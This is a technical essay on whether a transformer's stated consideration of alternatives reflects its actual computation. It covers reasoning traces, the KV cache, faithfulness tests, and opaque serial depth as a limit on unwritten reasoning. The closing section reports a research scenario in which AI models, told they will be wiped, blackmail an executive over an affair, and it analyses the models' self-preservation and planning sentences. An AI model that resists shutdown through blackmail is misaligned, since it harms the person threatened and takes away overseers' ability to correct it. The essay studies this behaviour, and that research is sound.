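# What it means for a transformer to have considered an alternative

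## How a transformer produces a choice, one token at a time

Nearly all current large language models are built on the transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their answers may also include statements about how they reached a recommendation, such as that they considered another option first.

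Suppose an engineer asks an assistant whether to move a company's customer database to a new server tonight. The assistant recommends waiting until Saturday, and adds that it considered migrating tonight but judged the risk too high. That remark could be true because the model's written reasoning describes tonight's migration and finds fault with it, or because the network compared the two dates in its internal computation without writing the comparison down. It is also possible that neither happened, and the remark appears because advice of this kind usually includes one. The answer could read the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, we need to know where in the model a comparison could take place and how its result could reach the recommendation.

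### From text to a next token

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. At each token's position, the network keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, which the layers update in turn. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, this vector encodes little more than the token's identity at the first layer and encodes a prediction of the next token at the last. The vectors at all layers and positions are called the model's activations.

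Each layer adds two things to the stream. The first comes from attention. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by fixed matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position p with the key at every position j up to and including p:

weight(p, j) = softmax over j of (query_p · key_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The layer multiplies the value at each of these positions by its weight, sums the results, and adds the total to the vector at p. Real models run many such operations, called heads, side by side. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

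Attention is therefore the only path between positions, as *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) points out. It carries information only forward through the text. Suppose the engineer mentioned that last night's backup failed. That fact can affect the vector at the end of the message only if attention in some layer gives weight to the positions of the words "backup failed".

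A transformer's activations can hold content unrelated to the word it is about to write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying a sentence about an old painting. The paper's readout method translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Claude wrote none of the calculation, but halfway through the word "crookedly", the method showed arithmetic terms in the early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers the rest of "crookedly".

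At the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the text so far ends in "I recommend", and "postponing" scores 3 while "migrating" scores 2. If those were the only candidates, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. That completes one forward pass. The software then either takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the assistant would start to recommend migrating in about one run out of four. Only the chosen token is added to the text, so the text doesn't show that "migrating" had a 27% probability when "postponing" was chosen.

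### What later passes can read

The software appends the new token to the text and runs the network again. The token goes in at the first layer, so every layer can work on it. The next pass can also read the activations of earlier positions, because the software stores the keys and values of every past token, at every layer, in the key-value cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides the process into prefill and decoding. During prefill, the network processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decoding, each pass handles only the newest token, adds its key and value to the cache, and attends to everything already there. So when the assistant produces the word after "I recommend", it draws on vectors that the network computed from the engineer's message many passes earlier.

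Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the keys and values in the cache are fixed functions of the residual stream, which the network can always recompute from the text. They removed the cache from six small models (135 million to 4 billion parameters), recomputed everything from scratch, and got exactly the same tokens under greedy decoding. As long as the whole text stays in view, the cache saves time but adds no information from outside the text. It can, however, hold a conclusion that the text leaves unstated. For example, if the prompt contains the rule "never migrate without a good backup" and the news that the backup failed, the cached vectors may already encode that the migration should not go ahead.

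*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) tested whether unstated conclusions of this kind drive a later decision. The prompt contained a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and a field giving the status. Li ran the prompt with one status, then replaced only the field's cached keys and values with those for a different status. If the model looked up the field when deciding, its decision should have changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the replacement produced essentially none of the change that a full rerun produces, whereas recomputing everything after the field produced all of it. The verdict, cancel or deny, was already stored in the vectors of later tokens, disproportionately punctuation marks and line breaks.

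Those later vectors might only have held a copy of the status. To rule that out, Li kept the status the same and changed one token of the rule so that the correct action reversed. Moving the later vectors from one version of the prompt to the other transferred the reversed decision almost completely, while moving the vector at the changed rule token transferred none of it.

The study is a preprint by one author at a company, and its core tests use a simple templated decision on models of modest size. Its claim that a handful of tokens hold the verdict seems less well supported than its claim that the verdict is held somewhere after the field. In the replication on two further model families, eight random later positions recovered 0.48 of the decision, against 0.95 for the eight most influential. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) points the same way, though. It reports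 that two much larger models store intermediate results at the positions of meaningless filler dots, and that replacing the cached vectors there with those from another example shifts the answer towards that example's answer.

Cached vectors can remain in use after the text they came from is hidden. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise each block of their reasoning, then hid the block from later passes but kept the summary's cached vectors, which the network had computed while the block was visible. When the researchers recomputed those vectors from the summary without the block, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, dropped by 15 percentage points, although the visible words had not changed. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes the same difficulty with outdated records, where masking a record leaves its influence in every later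 token that the network processed while the record was visible.

An option can thus go unmentioned and still affect tokens many passes later. However, each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so a result that first appears in the output of layer 40 is unavailable to the first 40 layers at every later position. This limit doesn't apply to a sampled token, which enters the next pass at the first layer.

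A network trained to predict the next token can also learn to store information for later ones. During training, an error at a later position sends a correction back through attention to the earlier positions it drew on, which favours features there that help only with later tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this "pre-caching" and compares it with a "breadcrumbs" account, in which the features that help with the next token happen to help with later ones too. It reports little pre-caching in small models and more in larger ones. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories while blocking the backward correction, and the models' prediction error rose from 2.53 to 3.29. Yet in Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, the features with the strongest signs of pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting words a few tokens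 ahead. Models do store information for later use, but we should not assume that all of it is part of a plan.

### The reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. The model generates it like any other output, with the same passes, random draws and cache. Once the answer begins, each new token can attend to the whole trace. A paragraph in the trace about migrating tonight would be available both as words and as the activations the network computed while processing them.

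Traces grew long through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the training adjusts the network to make the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a detailed account. The company started from a model without prior training on worked reasoning examples and used a template that asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. For each question the model produced 16 outputs. A rule checked whether the answer was right and the format correct, and the training compared each reward with the rest of its group:

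advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. Although training did not directly reward the content of the reasoning, responses grew steadily longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders.

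*DeepSeek-R1* treats the extra length as a strategy that the model discovered because it helps, which is probably part of the explanation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found another part. The training formula favors longer wrong answers because it divides each output's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens incurs a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens does. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that traces lengthen even on questions where every answer in the group is right and the advantage is therefore zero. It attributes this to hard questions, which teach the model a general habit of using reasoning words that it then applies to easy questions too. Training doesn't always lengthen responses, however. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two models became shorter during training.

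Developers now try to control reasoning length, often by penalising long correct answers, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters for accuracy mainly on questions the model can partly solve. A passage in the trace that begins "alternatively, migrate tonight" may therefore have contributed to the model's choice, or the model may have written it only because it learned to produce such passages. We can't tell which from the passage's presence alone.

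The reward was also based only on the answer and the format, not on whether the trace accurately recorded how the network reached the answer. Many of the released model's traces sound human because DeepSeek-AI first collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking and trained the model on them. A phrase like "I considered" can come from such examples as easily as from anything the network computed about databases.

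### Probes, steering and resampling

Researchers use three basic tools to find out what a model's activations and traces contribute to a choice. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from activations. For example, one could record the activations at the end of several hundred migration requests, label each request with the recommendation the model then gave, and check whether the probe predicts the recommendation on new requests. If it does, the information is present at that point, though the model may not use it.

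Steering tests whether a model uses the information a vector represents. The experimenter adds the vector to the activations while the model runs and watches whether the behaviour changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a vector for "lightning" was added at the positions of the user's message. Claude named lightning when asked what thought it detected, and did not say the word earlier in its reply.

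Resampling needs no access to activations. The experimenter cuts a trace at some point, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts the outcomes. If 90 of 100 continuations recommend postponing when the trace includes the paragraph about migrating tonight, and only 60 of 100 do after the paragraph is removed, then the paragraph affected the choice. However, removing the paragraph also removes the activations the network computed over it, so the experimenter cannot use the counts to separate the effect of the words from the effect of any unwritten conclusions the network stored in those activations.

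## Two meanings of "considered", and a test for each

In written consideration, a model describes an alternative in its reasoning trace, assesses it there, and can choose differently because of that text. In the engineer's case, the trace might contain "Migrate tonight? The last backup failed, so an error could lose data", and the model could attend to that passage while generating its recommendation. Internal consideration happens in the activations. The network represents migrating tonight and migrating on Saturday, compares them, and uses the result in its recommendation without writing the comparison down. In the strict case, the whole comparison happens within one forward pass.

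Both definitions require more than ordinary speech does. When a colleague says she considered a job offer, we assume that she thought about it, judged it, and would have accepted a better one. We rarely ask about these separately, because in people they are usually all true together. In a language model, one can be true without the others, so it helps to list them.

| Condition | In the reasoning trace | In the activations |
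|---|---|---|
| The alternative is present | The trace mentions migrating tonight | The activations carry information about migrating tonight |
| The model evaluates it | The trace gives reasons for or against it | The network computes how it compares with Saturday |
| The evaluation can affect the choice | A different verdict in the trace would change the recommendation | A different internal result would change the recommendation |
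| The evaluation does affect the choice here | Without the passage, the model would recommend postponing less often, or more often | Without the comparison, the same would be true |

Both kinds of consideration require the first three conditions. The fourth may or may not hold in a given case, and a model can weigh an option properly without meeting it.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes similar distinctions for the internal case. It separates information about possible futures, the processing that constructs or updates it, and its causal influence on the choice, and argues that each needs its own evidence. An observer who sees only that an agent turned left at a junction can't tell whether it compared two routes, repeated a cached response to a familiar scene, or followed a local rule.

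A token's probability also doesn't show, by itself, that the model considered an option. Suppose "migrating" has a 30% probability after "I recommend". That probability belongs to the word, which could be followed by "on Saturday" just as well as by "tonight". Training also pushes a model to match how often words appear in text, so if three in ten answers to similar questions begin this way, the network could produce 30% from the form of the question, without estimating tonight's risks. And every token in the vocabulary gets some probability on every pass, so if having a probability counted as being considered, the model would be considering tens of thousands of options each time.

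Sion grants that a probability distribution can represent several possible futures, so the 30% may satisfy the first condition in a weak sense. But we can't tell from it whether the network connects each action with its consequences and uses that connection to choose. Nor is the 30% evidence against consideration, since a close comparison between tonight and Saturday could produce the same figure.

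### Two paths from prompt to answer

Facts in the prompt can reach the answer by two paths:

prompt → activations → trace → answer

prompt → activations → answer

On the first path, the model writes something in the trace and later forward passes read it. On the second, information bypasses the trace, for instance when the answer's tokens attend directly to the engineer's message.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) separates the two with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Suppose the change is a hint in the prompt that favors one answer. The experimenter generates one trace with the hint and one without, then mixes prompts and traces:

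direct effect = P(answer | prompt with hint, trace written without it) − P(answer | prompt without hint, trace written without it)

indirect effect = P(answer | prompt without hint, trace written with it) − P(answer | prompt without hint, trace written without it)

Either path can have the larger effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated both effects for several open models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was in metadata, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the hinted answer. For one reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the trace moved the model away from the hinted answer.

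Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measured the path through the trace. They ran small models with and without a trace, overwrote the activations at the trace's positions with those from the run without one, and measured how far the probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they overwrote the same number of positions elsewhere. Their score runs from 0, where the trace positions matter no more than the controls, to 1. Averaged over layers, the score was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B.

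These scores do not prove that most answers bypass the trace, as the paper cautions. A model may read the trace in its early layers and move the information to other positions, after which overwriting the trace positions does nothing. The results also probably contain a copying error, since two unrelated models have identical entries in every column.

Knowing which path a hint's effect takes does not settle whether the model weighed anything. A hint can have a large direct effect on the answer, bypassing the trace, simply because the network copies the hint.

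### The effect of a written passage

For a passage in the trace, the obvious thing to measure is how much it changes the choice:

effect = P(choice | trace with the passage) − P(choice | trace resampled without it)

In the earlier example, the paragraph about tonight raised postponing from 60 to 90 of 100 continuations, an effect of +0.30. With 100 runs on each side, the standard error is about 0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain this effect, though it could easily produce a difference of 0.05. We can infer less about any single answer. If the paragraph never makes postponing less likely, it changed the answer in (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90, or one third, of the runs that contained it and ended in "postpone", and the other two thirds would have ended that way without it.

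The second term in the formula needs care because models often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) uses several versions of the measure. The simplest, for yes/no decisions, compares the probability of "yes" just after a sentence with the probability just before it. But in some of the "before" runs, the model goes on to write much the same sentence. If our model returns to tonight's migration in 80% of continuations, the baseline becomes 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84, and the measured effect shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06.

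A stricter version keeps only the continuations in which nothing similar appears later, which solves the problem of the returning idea. But runs in which the model never comes back to tonight may be unusual in other ways, and part of the measured effect may come from those. The stricter version also replaces the difference with the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so that it can handle more than two outcomes.

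The larger difficulty, which better resampling can't fix, is that a sound assessment can have almost no effect on the choice. Say a passage in the trace mentions the failed backup and concludes that tonight is too dangerous, and 97 of 100 continuations end in "Saturday". Without the passage, 96 of 100 still do, because the trace gives other good reasons for Saturday: the full team is available and few customers are online. The effect is only 0.01, even though nothing was wrong with the weighing. When a model correctly rejects a poor option, it usually makes the choice that its other reasons already favored. The stronger those reasons are, the closer the effect of the assessment will be to zero.

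People often do this. A driver checks her mirror, sees an empty lane and pulls out. She considered whether a car was coming, but she would have pulled out even if she hadn't looked.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) calls reasoning steps "epiphenomenal" if they come after the model has reached a stable answer and leave that answer's probability unchanged. The driver's glance would be epiphenomenal by that standard. The word fits better when a step could not have changed the answer whatever it contained, and a near-zero effect doesn't establish that.

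A large effect can also mislead. Just naming an option may make the model more likely to repeat it, so a passage can affect the choice even if it contains no evaluation. The formula addresses only the fourth condition, and only for the passage as a whole.

### The changed-merits test

The driver's glance counts as consideration because a car in the mirror would have stopped her. The changed-merits test is similar for a model: we make an alternative better or worse and check whether the choice changes. In the engineer's case, we could make tonight a better option by rewriting the message to say that last night's backup succeeded and the old server will be switched off in the morning. If the model still recommends Saturday, its claim that it considered tonight seems unfounded.

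An experimenter can test whether the result depends on the written passage by running both cases with and without the passage. The percentages below, invented to show the logic, are the share of runs that recommend migrating tonight.

| | Original facts (Saturday better) | Changed facts (tonight better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model free to discuss tonight in its trace | 3% | 80% |
| Continuations that discuss tonight filtered out | 4% | 30% |

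Writing about tonight changes the result by one percentage point with the original facts and by 50 points with the changed facts. The written evaluation could therefore affect the choice, even though it made almost no difference in the original case. If the lower right cell were also 80%, the model would be responding to the merits without the passage, and internal consideration would become a possible explanation.

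Changing the facts in the prompt is better than editing the model's verdict by hand. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions in a trace had smaller and less stable effects on decisions than sentences the model produced during resampling.

The test is based on an idea from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do, and some of them explain freedom as responsiveness to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on compatibilism illustrates the best-known version, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, with the example of Frank Zappa playing the banjo. If Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked for the electric guitar, Zappa would have put the banjo down. His response in that imagined case is evidence that he was responding to reasons in the actual case, when nobody asked for the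 guitar.

The example then adds a demon who will make Zappa keep playing the banjo if he wavers. Zappa would now keep playing no matter what Hendrix asked, but the demon does nothing and Zappa plays for his own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore ask how the mechanism that produced the action would respond to other reasons. A changed-merits test has to hold the mechanism fixed too. If a model first answered immediately, but the new facts cause it to write 3,000 words before answering, the experimenter has tested a different process from the one that gave the original answer.

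It isn't obvious when two cases involve the same mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a supplement on compatibilism, raises the objection that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to decide. The same problem arises in experiments on models, because a model's weights stay the same in every run but different inputs can produce very different computations. Experimenters can at best say exactly what stayed constant, such as the length of the trace or the text before the passage.

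Fischer and Ravizza also require a coherent pattern of responses. The supplement's example is Matilda, who would stop waltzing for $1,000. If she would not stop for $1,001 or any other sum, her response to $1,000 would hardly show that she was sensitive to money as a reason. By the same logic, a single switch in the recommendation from Saturday to tonight is weak evidence. A steady shift as the backup became more recent or the disadvantages of waiting grew would be more convincing.

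They also distinguish recognising a reason from acting on it, which separates the second condition from the third. Matilda might know that she ought to leave and help her injured mother, but keep waltzing. Likewise, a model could write that tonight has become the better option and then recommend Saturday. The change in the options' merits would have affected its written evaluation but not its choice.

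In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a related formal test for AI systems, including language models, that can identify which merit mattered. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money, and the destruction of the car was a side effect.

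For the engineer's question, this means guaranteeing that a migration tonight would lose no data. If the model then treats tonight as equal to Saturday, data safety was its reason for waiting. Ward and colleagues also extend the definition to reasons that work together. A model might advise against tonight because the backup failed and because nobody is on call. An experimenter who repairs only the backup would see no change in the advice and might wrongly conclude that the backup was irrelevant. Experimenters therefore need to change the merits in combination as well as one at a time.

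The changed-merits test is weak because a stored rule can also depend on the merits. A model that has learned "if the last backup failed, advise waiting" will change its advice when the backup succeeds, without comparing tonight with Saturday. In Li's experiment with cancelled orders, the decision depended on the order's status because the prompt contained a rule about status. The model had no competing options to weigh.

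The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible conditions and still process information differently. His best-known example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his conclusion about intelligence, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, is the basis for judging that it lacks intelligence. The changed-merits test has a problem whichever view of intelligence is right, because the problem requires only that different processes can produce the same pattern of choices.

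Experimenters can make the simpler rules a less plausible explanation by combining reasons in ways that training is unlikely to have covered, such as a failed backup on a server that will be flooded by morning. A rule about backups would give bad advice there. If the model's recommendations still track the balance of reasons, either a larger set of rules or a real comparison might explain them, and experimenters have to examine the activations to tell which.

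### Weighing that is only partly written

The two kinds of consideration are compatible, because forward passes produce every word of a trace. When the model writes "Migrate tonight? Too risky", some pass gave "Too" a higher probability than "Fine". The network may have compared outcomes or followed a familiar phrase, and "Too risky" looks the same either way.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. That person would write down the results needed next and leave out most of the thinking. The paper also uses the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is computed from all the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that writes the terms one by one needs 14 on the page to compute 42, but nobody could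 tell from the list how the program computes them. If the program worked out two terms per turn and wrote only the second, the list would also be missing terms.

They also argue that the model may not use the words with their ordinary meanings. A program that added 10 to every number it wrote, and subtracted 10 when reading it back, would work just as well. The example shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a reason to expect ordinary meanings to survive, which is that models first learn to predict human text, and this favors using words as people do. They add that much heavier reasoning training could weaken this effect.

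A model can also weigh an alternative over several passes without writing the weighing down. A trace might list only facts, such as the size of the database, the failed backup and the people working on Saturday. One pass, at the word "failed", might compute that tonight is unsafe, and a later pass, at "Saturday", might compute that the weekend is covered. The pass that begins the recommendation could then read both results from the cache and compare them. The evaluation happens in the activations, so this is internal consideration, though outside the strict case.

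Spreading the work over more positions lets the network do more in parallel, but it hardly lengthens the chain of steps, because a result that hasn't been written out as text can't return to a lower layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the length of the longest chain between interpretable steps, such as tokens, the opaque serial depth. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest, at maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the larger figure. Many of these operations are stages in long sums, so the bounds don't represent thousands of steps of reasoning. A comparison of two dates may well fit within such a limit, but a long plan with many dependent steps might not.

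*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines more exactly which steps count as interpretable. On its measure, depth mostly rises with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The paper also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some proposed designs would remove the limit by feeding vectors back into the network alongside or instead of words, so a model could deliberate at length about tonight's migration without writing any of it down.

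Both measures treat a token as an interpretable step whatever the word is, and Sheffield and colleagues do so even where later training has made the trace hard to read. So an ordinary transformer could, in principle, carry a result forward through a word unrelated to the alternative, such as "however" where "also" would have worked, and continue weighing from there. An experimenter could not detect this by deleting the passage about tonight, because the trace would not contain one. The choice would still respond to a change in the merits, but to find where the weighing took place, the experimenter would have to resample seemingly irrelevant words or intervene on the activations.

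## Alternatives written in the reasoning, and what they do to the choice

An alternative that the model writes out is easier to study, because an experimenter can remove it, reword it or watch what the model writes next. Suppose the model's trace on the database question says, "Saturday looks safest. Alternatively, migrate tonight, while traffic is low." The passes that produce the next words can attend to the alternative, which makes some continuations more likely. The model might now write "But the last backup failed", which it was unlikely to mention while discussing Saturday. When the recommendation begins, the passes that produce it can attend to the alternative and to everything the model wrote because of it.

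This chain can break at any point. The model may ignore the sentence about tonight, or it may spend a paragraph on tonight and then recommend what it would have recommended anyway. Researchers have measured each part of the chain, but mostly with reasons, hints and calculation steps. Few experiments have isolated alternatives, so much of the evidence applies to them only indirectly.

### Cutting traces short and inserting mistakes

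Much of the later work starts from tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran on a 175-billion-parameter assistant. They wanted to know how often reasoning is post-hoc, meaning the model writes it after the choice is already fixed. They sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The traces averaged about four sentences.

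The truncation test cuts each trace after zero sentences, one sentence, two sentences and so on, and has the model answer each time. If the answer with no reasoning matches the answer with the full trace, the trace probably didn't produce it. (Later researchers have checked for this with probes, which can sometimes read a choice from the activations before the trace begins.) The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

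In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the assistant had to find the share of the whole population that own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The assistant multiplied 20% by 30%, got 6%, found that 6% was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The trace clearly affected the answer here. The eight tasks ranked in almost exactly the same order on this test as they had on truncation.

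The researchers also replaced the trace with dots, which did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased it, which lowered accuracy only a little. The benefit of reasoning therefore seemed to come from the trace's content, although work by Brauer and colleagues on filler dots suggests that newer models can also do some useful computation without words. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the trace, perhaps because these models could already answer without it. A trace can also influence the answer without improving it. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost 5 percentage points, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on several tasks where reasoning helped.

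Researchers still use all four tests, for example in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares languages. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a shorter version of the dots test, with a single ellipsis in place of the whole trace, and counts the trace as faithful if the answer then changes. But such tests reveal little about any one alternative. Cutting the trace after the third sentence removes everything that follows, and a planted arithmetic error isn't an option the model might choose.

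### Why later work lets the model continue

Truncation also has a serious flaw as a test of alternatives, because an alternative often affects the answer by changing what the model writes next, and forcing an answer prevents the model from writing it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each of the five hexadecimal digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed for 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero of the whole number doesn't count.

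In its 13th sentence, the model switched methods and began converting the number to decimal. The researchers let the model continue 100 times from each point in the trace. The share of correct answers fell steadily from the 6th sentence to the 12th, then jumped at the 13th. This jump didn't appear when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, presumably because the model had chosen a better method but hadn't yet carried it out.

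The main experiment used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences per trace. For every sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with 100 that began just before it. From the second group, they used only the runs in which the replacement sentence meant something different.

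The researchers then had another language model sort the sentences by function. When they forced the model to answer without further reasoning, calculations appeared to matter most. When they let it continue, planning and "uncertainty management" sentences mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The decision to convert a number to decimal is less predictable than the arithmetic that follows. Once the model has decided to convert, the arithmetic is largely settled, and if a line of it is deleted, the model usually writes a similar one.

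Most written alternatives would fall under uncertainty management, which the labelling instructions define as expressing confusion, re-evaluating and proposing alternative plans. This category covered about 14% of the sentences and was one of the two most influential, but we can't tell whether the alternatives or the expressions of doubt account for its influence. The alternatives are also different routes to a single right answer, whereas the engineer is choosing between two actions. The researchers picked problems where the outcome was open, so we should expect smaller effects on problems that the model nearly always gets right.

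### From one sentence to the next

Bogdan and colleagues also measured how one sentence changes the probability of another. They let the model continue with and without the first sentence, and counted how often something close in meaning to the second appeared:

effect of A on B = P(B appears | A kept) − P(B appears | A replaced)

In one problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It calculated 89 and then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised by 0.32 the probability of a later sentence in which the model said it would recheck step by step. The model later proposed recounting the 4s in the hundreds place, and that sentence raised by 0.43 the probability of one confirming the count.

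The trace still ended in a wrong answer. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place, but there are 49, so the difference is 90. The written doubts strongly affected the next sentences, but the model used them to check its count for the hundreds place, which was already right. An alternative can fail in the same way. The sentence about tonight's migration might lead to a long discussion of network traffic that never addresses the failed backup.

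To see whether attention carries these effects, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the hexadecimal problem, this linked the model's decision to recheck its answer of 20 to the sentence pointing out that 19 and 20 conflict, and to the eventual explanation of why 20 was wrong. Across the 20 traces, however, the blocking results agreed only loosely with the resampling results, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Blocking also puts the network in a situation that never occurred in training.

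Some attention heads focus on a small number of earlier sentences, mainly plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks. On a set of 32 maths problems, disabling the 512 of 1,920 heads that do this most reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%. Disabling 512 other heads, matched by layer, reduced it to 37%. Yet self-checks, which received a lot of this attention, had relatively little effect on the final answer in the resampling tests. Attention lets a sentence influence what follows, but strong attention doesn't guarantee that the sentence changes the answer.

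### Reasons and plans in a blackmail scenario

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a choice between actions. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company, and learns from the company's emails that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. It can accept the wipe, argue against it on professional grounds, deceive someone, report Kyle, hint at a threat or blackmail him outright. The researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence.

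They measured a sentence's effect with the KL divergence:

KL(P, Q) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × ln(P(outcome) / Q(outcome))

In this study, P is the distribution of outcomes without the sentence and Q is the distribution with it. The KL divergence is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they become more different. In our earlier database example, the paragraph about tonight raised "postpone" from 60% to 90%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.31. A change from 50% to 53% gives only about 0.002.

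Macar and colleagues also measured how persistently a deleted idea returns, which they call resilience. They resampled from the deleted sentence onwards and looked for the closest match to it in the new text. If the match was similar enough, they resampled again from there, counting the rounds until the idea no longer returned.

With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. When the researchers kept deleted ideas out of the trace, sentences that planned an action stood out, such as one proposing to email Kyle and make clear that his affair would come to light. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Two samples of 100 continuations would often differ by more than that by chance, so the measured effect is practically zero. This result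 is more striking because the labelling rules put any plan that emphasised survival into the self-preservation category.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are closer to post-hoc rationalisation than to causes of the blackmail. We should apply this only to the sentences, because the emails about the 5 pm wipe stay in the prompt when a sentence about survival is removed, and the model can still respond to them. To test whether the threat of being wiped matters, an experimenter would have to remove the threat itself, as in a changed-merits test. Macar and colleagues make a similar reservation and say that their null result isn't definitive.

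The planning result is closer to our question than the self-preservation result, because the planning sentences describe options rather than reasons. But every trace in this sample ended in blackmail, and many of the planning sentences probably describe the blackmail itself. The experiment shows that writing down a plan can help bring it about. It doesn't give a separate figure for options the model wrote down and rejected, such as a professional appeal to Kyle.

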